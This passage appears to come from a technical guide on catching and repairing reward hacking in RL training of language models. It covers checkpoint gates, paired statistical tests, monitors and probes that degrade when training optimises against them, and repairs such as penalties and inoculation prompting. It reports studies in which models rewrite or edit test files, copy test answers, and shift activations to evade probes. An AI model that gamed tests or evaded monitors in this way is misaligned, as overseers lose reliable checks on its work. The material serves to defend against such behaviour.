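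In one training run against a weak monitor, the AUC of a strong held-out monitor fell from 0.996 to 0.810. If the scores for hacks and honest code are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would have caught 92% of hacks before training and 14% after. The strong monitor still scored hacks highly, but it had begun to score honest code highly too. The weak monitors and both probes ended up no better than chance.

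In other runs, a monitor's scores for hacks fell but stayed above its scores for honest code. The monitor would then miss hacks at the old threshold but could catch them again at a lower one. A developer should therefore also use the fresh answers labelled at each gate to reset the threshold.

These probes read the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model, so their decline must come from changes in the text. Probes that read the current policy's activations are also affected by the drift mentioned earlier, which *The Obfuscation Atlas* found whether or not the reward included a detector penalty.

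OpenAI accidentally trained on a signal it meant to keep out of training when some of its graders could see the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers want to keep readable for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that a measure of how well monitors can use this reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research regards this as moderately strong evidence against serious damage because a very large effect would have shown up, although a small one could have gone unnoticed.

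### What decides the choice

The overlap between checks' errors matters more than the number of checks. In MacDermott's example, adding a second test that is as good as the first, with independent errors, would raise the aligned share of models that pass both from 50% to 90%, and it would take 11 runs on average to get such a model. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the share is only 64%. If all of them do, the second test adds nothing. Overlap also makes a held-out check less useful after training on another check, as with two preference models trained on halves of one dataset.

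Before committing to a large run, a developer can train on one check in a small run, using tasks with known answers, and see whether the other checks still catch the remaining failures. Aether Research recommends having empirical or theoretical grounds to expect that a held-out check will keep working after training, since its researchers could not have predicted the direction of the effects they found. The performance of its monitors declined gradually, so testing a few times during a run should give earlier warning than a single test at the end, though repeated use also weakens the check.

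A developer with money for many runs can keep the best test out of training and use it on small trial runs to find out which training methods work. This makes better use of the test than repeatedly drawing methods from a list that includes bad ones. If the developer has money for only one run, the case for training on a check that might improve the base rate is stronger, provided that another good check is kept out of training.

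A July 2025 entry in *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* proposes a middle course. When the monitor flags an action, the policy has to try again without misbehaving, and only the second attempt contributes to the gradient. The rate of flagged first attempts then remains informative, though the training could still change how the policy behaves on them. Prasad and colleagues' system works in a similar way, and its training did have some of this effect, since the policy's unaided answers also contained fewer errors.

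A critic in the discussion of Nanda's post argues that everything depends on having a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the chain of thought, and then the activations, but one who trains on activations may have nothing left to examine. Nanda replies that a model's internals can be checked in many ways, and that other methods may still work if linear probes fail. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test. A developer with only one trustworthy check should keep it out of the reward until there is evidence that a second check still works after training on the first.

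## Deciding whether a checkpoint passes the gate

Developers should fix the rule for a gate before they see any scores, because someone who has just paid for a training block can easily find reasons to accept a small drop. The rule says which checks count, which earlier checkpoints the new one must match, how large a drop fails it and how often the checks run. For the coding model, it might look like this:

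| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Checks | 400 held-out tasks scored with hidden tests, and 3,000 attempts searched for edits to the test files |
| Compared with | The last checkpoint that passed and the best one so far |
| Failing result | A drop in hidden-test passes that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, or any confirmed edit to a test file |
| Frequency | Every 50 training steps |

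If the developer compared each checkpoint only with the one before, a policy could lose one point per block and pass ten gates in a row. Also comparing it with the best checkpoint so far prevents this, but, as explained earlier, luck has probably inflated that checkpoint's recorded score. The developer should therefore sample new answers from the older checkpoints at each gate, which removes the luck in the answers but not in the choice of items. Running all the checkpoints on the same server also helps. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

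### Comparing the same items in pairs

Suppose the last accepted checkpoint passes 320 of the 400 tasks (80%) and the new one passes 300 (75%). If the developer treats these as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 · 0.20/400 + 0.75 · 0.25/400) ≈ 2.9 points,

so the drop is 1.7 standard errors.

This calculation discards useful information, because both checkpoints attempted the same tasks. A task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the luck of drawing hard tasks affects both scores and largely cancels in the difference. Suppose 60 tasks (15%) changed result, 40 from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass. The paired standard error depends only on these changes:

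√((0.15 − 0.05²)/400) ≈ 1.9 points.

The same drop is now 2.6 standard errors. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls this reduction in variance "free" because it needs no extra data.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of this comparison, based on Quinn McNemar's 1947 test. If the two checkpoints are equally good, each changed task is as likely to have gone one way as the other. The developer therefore calculates the chance of getting 40 or more heads in 60 coin tosses, which is about 0.7%. The unpaired calculation gives about 4.5%, so under the 1% rule only the paired test fails this checkpoint. A looser rule would cause too many false alarms over a long run. With one comparison at each of 20 gates and independent errors, a policy that never changed would have a 64% chance of failing at least once under a 5%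 threshold, compared with 18% under a 1% threshold.

Kübler and colleagues tested models compressed to reduce running costs. One version of Llama-3.1 8B lost 0.79 points of accuracy over about 25,000 questions, which is about 4.2 standard errors in a paired comparison but only 1.8 in an unpaired one. When they reran the original model with the same settings, 1.3% of the results changed, because rounding errors can alter an answer even when the program always picks the most likely token. Other hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. A developer should therefore compare how many answers became correct with how many became wrong, since a large number of changed results isn't evidence of damage.

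The paired test assumes independent items. Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the simple estimate in one reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage. A developer with several versions of each task should average the change across those versions, then treat each task as one item.

### What a pass can rule out

A checkpoint that shows no clear drop may still be worse. Kaplan measures a check's sensitivity by its minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, or about 5.4 points for the 400 coding tasks. With Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests, the test could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so a model whose refusal rate fell by 10 points would usually pass.

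If a checkpoint fails only when its score has clearly dropped, a small probe set also makes the gate easier to pass. The developer can avoid this by passing a checkpoint only when the results rule out a drop larger than a stated tolerance. Suppose the probe set has 400 tasks, 15% of results change and the tolerance is 5 points. A checkpoint with an observed drop of 1 point would pass, because the upper 95% limit on the true drop is 4.2 points. An observed drop of 3 points would be inconclusive, with a limit of 6.2 points, and the developer would need more tasks. With only 50 tasks, a checkpoint could not pass even if its score had not changed, because the limit would be 9 points.

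Sampling several answers to each item also reduces noise. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. The total reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled, because the choice of items still adds variance. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour the developer wants to measure.

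Developers can also average over successive checkpoints. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging works well for choosing between two training methods, but it makes a gate slower to detect a fall in performance, because the latest checkpoint contributes only a fifth of the average.

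Pairing doesn't remove the luck in picking the best of several checkpoints. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Stopping after two successive falls

A simpler rule uses only the direction of each change. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run after its held-out score has fallen twice in a row and keeping the best earlier checkpoint. The paper tests the rule in a simulated cluster that runs 200 fine-tuning jobs, 80% of them RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the held-out score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declines. In the rest, it keeps improving to the end. The simulator evaluates each RLHF run six times, once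 after every 15% of its length.

| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive falls | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| A fixed point in every RLHF run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Precision is the share of stopped runs that were over-optimising, and recall is the share of over-optimising runs that the rule stopped. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it stopped. The fixed rule stops every RLHF run, so its false-alarm rate for RLHF should be 100%. The figure is 64.5%, probably because the count also includes the other fine-tuning jobs, which this rule doesn't stop. If so, the two-falls rule still stops only about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs.

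The larger problem is that the simulated healthy runs keep improving throughout, so two successive falls are rare, whereas real runs often level off. On a flat run with independent noise, every ordering of the six scores is equally likely. Of the 720 orderings, 371 contain two successive falls, so the rule would stop 52% of these harmless runs. Reducing the noise would not lower this rate, because the rule treats a tiny fall the same as a large one. Over 20 evaluations, the rule would stop about 97% of flat runs.

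Requiring three successive falls reduces the false-alarm rate on a flat run to 11% over six evaluations. But in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, it also reduced the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, so many over-optimising runs would have continued. It is probably better to keep the two-falls rule as a prompt to look closer, and to stop only if a paired test also shows a clear drop from the best checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of simulated curve are idealised, and say the main validation still missing is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

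### Classing changes in reward and judge score

The rules so far use only the held-out score. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, also uses the proxy reward and classes each change between two checkpoints by the directions in which the two scores moved. The experiments used policies about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Claude served as the main judge, rating answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and a second judge from OpenAI measured disagreement. In the most aggressive setting, which used PPO without a KL penalty, Abahana compared answers to 64 prompts over four intervals, making 256 transitions:

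| Proxy reward | Judge score | Class | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |

In the other 136 transitions, at least one of the scores did not change. The classes are useful because a fall in judge score can have different causes. If the proxy reward fell too, training may have become unstable, and a better reward model might not help.

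Abahana reports the 37 cases as a reward-hacking rate of 14.45%, which is weak evidence that any hacking took place. The tolerance for noise was only 0.00000001, so almost any movement counted as a change. If the directions were coin tosses, each of the four classes would have about 30 transitions, and differences at least as large as these would occur about half the time. Over all settings, the two scores moved in opposite directions 249 times and together 199 times. This hints at a real mismatch, although all the transitions came from the same 64 prompts.

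Abahana also argues that hacking concentrates on particular prompts, because 38 of the 64 prompts had two or more of the 127 cases. But scattering 127 cases at random over 64 prompts would also give about 38 prompts with two or more, so this count isn't evidence of concentration.

In 3 of 12 settings, the average scores showed no reward hacking between any two checkpoints, even though the scores on some individual prompts did. Noise could easily explain this as well. Averages can still hide failures on individual prompts, because a policy that gains 1 point on 54 prompts and loses 4 on the other 10 has a higher average than before. Developers should keep the results for each prompt, but they need to know how many apparent failures noise would produce.

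Kaplan's null test gives a baseline for comparing checkpoints. The developer samples two sets of answers from the same checkpoint, scores both and classifies the differences as if they came from different checkpoints. If 14% of prompts show "reward hacking" between two samples from one checkpoint, the same figure between two checkpoints is not evidence of reward hacking.

### Warning signs that need no realised check

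Hidden tests and independent graders cost money, and repeated use wears out a probe set. Developers can watch cheaper signs at every training step:

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference | A policy that has moved unusually far or broken down | An exploit that changes few tokens |
| Answer length | Padding and answers cut off at the length limit | Exploits of normal length |
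| Repetition | Loops and degenerate text | Fluent exploits |
| Disagreement between graders | Exploits that work on only one grader | Errors that the graders share |

KL alone is an unreliable sign of over-optimisation, because an exploit such as a flattering tone may increase it very little, as Wang and colleagues note. Longer answers are an ambiguous sign, because a model may also write more as it learns to reason through harder problems.

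Length and repetition are more informative when the developer measures them separately for the highest-scoring answers. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which a teacher model scores a student model's own answers. In a run that later collapsed, the answers that scored highest relative to the others were almost all incorrect, and were much longer and more repetitive than the rest. Such answers were rare at the start, so they would barely have affected an average over all answers. Sorting a batch by reward and reading the top tenth could have exposed the problem before training amplified it.

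Agreement between graders is weak evidence that a checkpoint is good. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four language models, including the one being trained. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The model being trained had found wrong answers that the group rated highly.

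Abahana combined KL, length, repetition, grader disagreement and the current proxy and judge scores in a statistical model that predicts reward hacking before the next checkpoint. The model ranked a future hacking case above a non-hacking case 82% of the time and caught 79% of the hacking cases, but only one alarm in six was correct. Because it used judge scores, it did not rely only on signs that are easy to obtain.

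Even this result may be due in large part to chance. The strongest predictor of "reward hacking" was a high current judge score, and a low current proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because unusually high or low scores tend to move back toward the average at the next measurement. Higher KL, more repetition and more disagreement between judges all lowered the predicted risk, though a developer would expect them to raise it. Abahana also split the data at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test data, and it isn't clear that the predictions would hold for a new run.

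Asking the policy about its tests may give a more specific warning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with known loopholes. Its pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. At each checkpoint, they asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what the tests failed to check. Two other language models scored the replies. The model got better at all three questions before it began to hack regularly, and checkpoints that scored well tended to hack more later, even if they had hacked little so far. This suggests a useful extra check, but a model can identify a loophole without exploiting it, so a high score is a reason to run the full gate early but not to fail the checkpoint.

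### How often to run the gate

Experience with earlier runs is only a rough guide to when hacking will begin. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 RL runs on programming problems and recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. This step varied between repeated runs with identical settings, and a model that hacked more at the start did not always reach it sooner. When they used five runs to predict the typical onset in five others with the same settings, the error averaged 24%. Sampling more answers per prompt or putting easy problems first could make hacking start earlier, so a developer who changes either should not rely on onset times from earlier runs.

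The interval between gates should therefore depend on how quickly hacking can spread. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, most of the rise to a hacking rate of about 65% happened in the last 60 steps. With a gate every 100 steps, the developer could have missed the whole rise, while a gate every 20 steps would have given about three chances to notice it. Frequent checks also helped in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, where the two-falls rule saved 24% of the planned computing time when evaluations came after every 5% of a run, compared with less than 1% when they came after every 30%. More frequent gates also produce more false alarms, so a reasonable compromise is to run full gates at moderate intervals and add one whenever there is a sudden change in a sign that takes little compute to track.

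Runs reach the thresholds that researchers use to label reward hacking too late for those thresholds to serve as a gate. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking when exploits outnumber correct answers, or when its accuracy falls below half the starting model's. These criteria are clear enough for comparing experiments, but a developer who waited for a model to meet one would already have reinforced the exploit for many steps.

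### Floors for severe behaviour

Some behaviours are so serious that no improvement elsewhere should make up for them. Suppose a gate averages ten checks. If nine improve by 3 points and the share of tasks completed without deleting a user's files falls by 5 points, the average still rises by 2.2 points. A floor is a separate minimum standard, and a checkpoint that falls below it fails whatever its other scores are.

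In Kaplan's preliminary experiment, a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice became clearly more willing to seek resources and influence for itself, but its average score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change. For skills where a decline would be less serious, Kübler and colleagues suggest testing the largest drop on any one benchmark as well as the pooled result. The pooled test is better at detecting a small decline in every skill, and the largest-drop test is better at detecting a decline in only one.

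Checking that a rare behaviour stays below a threshold takes many attempts. If the developer finds no edits to the test files in n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, or 1% after 300 attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. This limit applies only to tasks like those in the probe set, so a policy that edits tests only on very hard problems could attempt thousands of easy ones without making an edit.

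Large samples also produce false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of honest attempts would flag about 15 of 3,000 at every gate, so someone has to read the flagged attempts before the developer fails the checkpoint.

A limit of zero harmful compliance is not always workable. Before any fine-tuning, Kaplan's main model already complied with 13% of the harmful requests, so a rule that allowed none would have failed every checkpoint. The developer can instead choose a maximum before training. This maximum should stay the same throughout, because if it were reset to match each newly accepted checkpoint, a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

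The settings used for the check also matter. Kaplan fine-tuned the same model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and measured how often the model declined to seek extra resources or influence. With reasoning switched off, this rate was 30 points lower than for a version trained only on correct advice. When the model reasoned before answering, the rate was only about 1 point lower, which was within the noise. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, not RL, but they are a good reason to test each floor with every reasoning setting that users will have.

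## What to do when reward rises and checks fall

When a checkpoint fails its gate while the reward is still rising, the developer should stop training before looking for the cause. Every further update makes a rewarded exploit more common, and a policy that uses several exploits at once is harder to diagnose. The developer should then repeat the check on fresh items, read the outputs on which the reward and the check differ most, and decide whether the fault lies in the check, the reward, the environment or the optimiser. The developer should return to an earlier checkpoint, make a repair and retrain only after this diagnosis. The failed checkpoint, its outputs and the exact versions of the grader and environment are worth keeping because the diagnosis and the repair depend on them.

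### Repeating the check on fresh items

A single failed gate can be a false alarm. Suppose that 5% of training blocks damage the policy, and that the gate fails 80% of damaged checkpoints and 1% of sound ones. Then 4% of all checkpoints are damaged and fail, while 0.95% are sound and fail, so a checkpoint that fails has an 81% chance of being damaged. If it fails again on a fresh set of the same size, the chance rises to 99.7%. The developer should also test the last accepted checkpoint on the fresh set, to compare the two checkpoints item by item.

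Retesting the checkpoint on fresh items guards against an unlucky choice of items but not against faulty scoring. If a hidden test wrongly rejects an output format that the policy now uses more often, the checkpoint will fail on the fresh items too. These items should come from a reserve kept for this purpose, so that the final test set stays unused.

### Reading the outputs with the largest gap

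For the coding model, the outputs to read are functions that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Some may contain only ordinary mistakes, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, so someone has to read the code to tell these from exploits. If an exploit appears in one in ten of these functions, a developer who reads 30 chosen at random has a 96% chance of seeing it. It also helps to read the last accepted checkpoint's answers to the same tasks, since a habit that was equally common before the drop cannot explain the drop.

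A language model can do a first check for reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which, every five training steps, a large model receives 32 of the policy's answers with their reward scores and a label showing whether each scored above the average for its prompt. The model looks for suspicious patterns among the above-average answers, which training reinforces. A pattern counts only if it appears under at least two prompts.

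Even a small sample can be informative early in a run. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training grader made more errors as training went on, but the share of each kind barely changed, so a developer who had read an early sample would have seen the same kinds of error as in a late one.

### Check, reward, environment or optimiser

| Fault in | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
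| The check | Correct outputs fail | Run known correct solutions through it |
| The reward | Wrong outputs score well in a clean environment | Rescore them with a stronger grader or more tests |
| The environment | Outputs score well only through access the policy should not have | Rescore them in a clean copy |
| The optimiser | Reward and check fall together, or the text degenerates | Repeat the block with smaller updates |

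When reward rises while a check falls, the optimiser is rarely the main cause, because it is raising the reward as intended. A high learning rate can still make an exploit spread faster than the gates can catch it.

Several faults can occur together. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on software repositories in which model-based judges sorted tasks with no successful attempt into hard tasks, underspecified tasks, broken environments and grading failures. Other judges checked whether passing solutions exploited gaps in the tests, and whether hidden tests required something the task never stated. The developers also looked for nearly identical patches with different grades, which is an easy way to find a faulty check because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

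Faults in the environment are often the easiest to repair. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a coding agent obtained the reference solution from the repository's history or by downloading the original source code. The developers hid the history and blocked network access except to approved services. Beam's developers also removed later history and graded each patch in a separate environment so that changes to the agent's workspace could not directly affect grading.

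To tell whether a fault in a rubric-based reward lies in the grader or the rubric, a developer can rescore the answers with stronger judges, first with the rubric and then without it. They can also measure grader errors before training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria in the untrained policy's answers, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% of each. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score kept improving to the end of the medical run, but the rubric's omissions remained.

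Stronger judges are expensive, so the same paper proposes a signal based on the policy's own probabilities. The developer samples answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measures how much less likely those answers are, per token, without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In four runs, the signal's correlation with the stronger judges' reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training while the training reward kept rising. But the method assumes the rubric is correct, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out.

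### Which checkpoint to return to

The failed checkpoint is a poor starting point for resuming training, since Wolf and colleagues' badly over-optimised policies did not recover even with new reward models. The last checkpoint to pass the gate is the natural alternative, but it may already use the exploit at a low rate. Suppose each block of training multiplies the exploit's odds by ten, so its share of answers rises from 0.1% to 1%, 9% and 50%. When the exploit appears in 0.1% of answers, a developer who inspects 300 of them has only a 26% chance of seeing it. Going back one more block without changing the reward would only delay the exploit by one block.

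Gates should count failed attempts at hacking as well as successful ones, because a model that tries and fails may succeed later in training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that could rewrite their tests. In about the first ten steps they often did so, but their solutions usually failed even the rewritten tests and earned little reward. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, but from about step 25 they returned to rewriting tests, this time in a way that passed. A developer who counted only successful hacks could easily have accepted the checkpoint at step 20.

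The tendency to cheat may also predate the RL run. The models that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned on slightly contaminated data almost never cheated at the start of RL, yet several learned to do so within 100 steps. When the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating, all three small models began to cheat sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%. Returning to the first step of RL would not remove this tendency, so the developer would have to return to the model from before the fine-tuning and clean the data.

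One way to test a candidate checkpoint is to train a few disposable copies of it in isolation on the unrepaired reward. If the exploit spreads much sooner than it did in the original run, the checkpoint probably still has a tendency to use it. *SimHack* found that hacking starts at different times in runs with identical settings, so several copies are necessary.

### Why a larger λ is not a repair

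Raising the KL coefficient λ is the easiest change to make after a failed gate, but it does not change which answers earn reward. It can appear to work because the exploit spreads more slowly. If an exploit earns Δ more than an honest attempt, its odds against that attempt at the optimum are exp(Δ/λ) times its odds in the reference policy. When Δ is positive, a larger λ makes this increase smaller, but training still raises the exploit's odds. Repairing the reward so that Δ is negative makes training lower those odds at every λ.

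After such a repair, a large λ can even help preserve the exploit. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers use the exploit, and the repaired reward scores them 0.5 lower than honest attempts. At λ = 0.1, the exploit's share falls to 0.07%, but at λ = 0.5 it falls only to 3.9%, because the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference. The developer should therefore measure KL from a model that doesn't use the exploit. A larger λ makes more sense when the reward model is accurate near the reference and unreliable further away, as in Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a weak judge.

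In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a KL penalty with a repair that targets the exploit itself. They first trained a network to pick out the RL-trained model's answer from among answers the model gave before RL. The network's score approximates what RL had rewarded. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into simpler features, to split this score into each feature's contribution. Finally, they flagged features that contributed unusually strongly to the scores of known hacked answers, and trained the model further on a reward that subtracted those features' contributions.

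| Training | Gold reward | Proxy reward minus gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 |
| RL with the flagged features subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 |
| Imitation of the model's own cleanest high-scoring answers | 4.12 | 0.71 |

The KL penalty closed about a quarter of the gap, while the targeted repair closed more than three quarters. The table includes only one λ, so a stronger penalty might have done better. The imitation method achieved most of the improvement with about half the compute. All the targeted methods need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so they are of little use against an exploit the developer has not yet found.

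### Penalising or removing what a monitor flags

A monitor that detects the exploit can directly lower the reward for using it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tests this on Qwen3-4B with programming problems. Code earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, but the model could replace the function that ran them. In earlier experiments on this loophole, every unmonitored run began to hack within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, these models hacked on 79% of evaluation problems, up from almost none.

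The earlier round compared penalising flagged answers with screening, which leaves them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty held hacking at about zero, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. Screening also became dangerous when an inaccurate monitor discarded most of a batch, because the few exploits it had missed then dominated the update. But with inaccurate monitors, penalties reduced coding ability more than screening did, because they punished wrongly flagged honest answers that screening would only have left out.

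In an earlier experiment, a penalty based on an activation probe prevented hacking in all three runs. A newer study used ten runs per setting and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Most of its runs with a probe or a language-model judge as the monitor still ended in reward hacking. The two results are compatible because the earlier probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while the newer one was trained on other data. When the researchers trained a probe on outputs from three unmonitored runs, it suppressed hacking. But in runs with a new data order, the policy's activations still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

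Accuracy before training poorly predicted which monitors would work. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate, with random errors, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A policy can learn to produce the kinds of answer that a real monitor misjudges, but it can't learn to exploit random errors because they have no pattern.

The rewards in this environment show how large a penalty must be. A hack earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it. With a penalty of 3 and a 90% detection rate, it earns 0.8 on average. If the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.2 + 3s on average, so hacking still earns more on problems with a success rate below 20%. A penalty of 4 changes the averages to −0.1 and 0.1 + 3s, so an honest attempt earns more on every problem. But if the policy learns to hack in a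 way that the monitor catches only half the time, a hack earns 1.5 on average even with the larger penalty, which is more than an honest attempt earns on problems with a success rate below 47%.

This calculation helps explain why easier training problems reduced hacking in the study, with or without a monitor. The researchers also found that penalties with more influence on the reward suppressed hacking better but more often led to evasion, so the largest penalty is not always best. In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose the order of prompts and find the riskiest ones. These changes delayed hacking by 96.6% in later RL runs. This helps in a run of fixed length, but the model can still get reward from the exploit.

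### Penalties, clean data and inoculation

Khalifa and colleagues tested fixes on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that already tended to cheat, so their experiment resembles retraining from a checkpoint that has the problem. They gave an honest pass a reward of 1, a failure 0 and a detected hack 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They also tried telling the model not to touch the tests, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model to use the loophole and the developer removes that instruction after training. Finally, they repeated the fine-tuning without the cheating examples and ran the same RL.

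| Repair | Hacking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Below 20%, lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild instruction | Below 20% | Settled near 40% |
| Strict instruction | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Clean fine-tuning data | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest |

The first four repairs left similar hacking rates, but one of them destroyed the model's ability to do the task, which a developer who looked only at the hacking rate would have missed. The penalty also reduced copying of test answers in other tasks, from 38% of passing solutions to 15% on HumanEval, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. Inoculation looked less reliable in the earlier Qwen3-4B experiments, where the model hacked little after training in some runs and learned the exploit almost completely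 in others.

Even with p = 0.75, a hack earned 0.25 on a puzzle that the model could not solve, which is more than an honest failure earned. Every hack in this environment changed a file, so a developer could have detected it with a simple file comparison and set its reward to zero. Making the test file read-only would be simpler still. Khalifa and colleagues recommend separating files in this way in real training systems.

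### Penalties written during training

The earlier repairs assume that the developer knows the exploit. Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, turns the patterns that its language model finds into new penalties while training continues. The reward becomes

R(x, y) = score from the reward model − w · (number of active penalties that y triggers),

with w = 0.5. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and the program drops a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on counselling replies and on short stories, and used outside benchmarks to measure quality:

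| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, Dynalize's average score late in training was higher than the best score reached without it, so it did better than stopping the original run at its peak. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but a different judge, Kimi K3, gave the same ranking. The patterns were often harmless in a single answer but became a problem when repeated across many. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

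The researchers then tried to repair the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of answers to the original 30,000 or so, each pairing a good answer that triggered no penalty with an answer to the same prompt that triggered at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model showed the same rise and fall in quality, with mostly different exploits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test data (78.6% and 78.5%), so that test could not have predicted whether retraining would help. One round of retraining on known exploits therefore does not justify another long run without gates.

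### Choosing which outputs to label

The choice of outputs to label may explain why some repairs to a judge fail. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a developer who can afford only a few expert labels, uses them to correct a judge and then trains on the corrected judge under a KL penalty. They prove that the resulting loss, compared with training on the true reward, is at most

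C · V / (2λ),

where V is the variance of the judge's remaining error over the distribution from which the developer drew the labelled outputs. C is the largest factor by which any output is more likely under the policies that training could produce than under that distribution. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million when the developer samples outputs to label, and 1% in the trained policy, C is at least 10,000.

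Their method, envelope sampling, therefore draws outputs from a policy already optimised against the flawed judge, with extra weight on those that are rare even there. They tested it on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes and so overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. In each version, another model rewrote the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes:

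| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A second experiment tested whether a model would agree with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. The original model agreed only 3.1% of the time, so labelling every answer that mattered took more than 14,000 of its samples, compared with about 450 from the envelope. The clinical study used GPT-5.6 Terra in place of physicians, so its quality scores are only as reliable as that model's judgement.

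When a checkpoint fails a gate, its outputs are a much better source of examples for repairing the judge than the clean model's, because the checkpoint has already been optimised against the flawed reward. According to Dandapanthula and colleagues, the extra weighting is needed when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts.

### Matching the repair to the information available

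| Repair | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Removing access in the environment | Knowledge of the route the exploit takes |
| Cleaning the fine-tuning data | A correctness check on every example, once |
| Penalty or screening | A detector that runs on every answer and keeps working as the policy changes |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the exploit |
| Dynalize | A model to find patterns and another to check every answer |
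| Envelope sampling | A few expert labels and a policy trained on the flawed judge |
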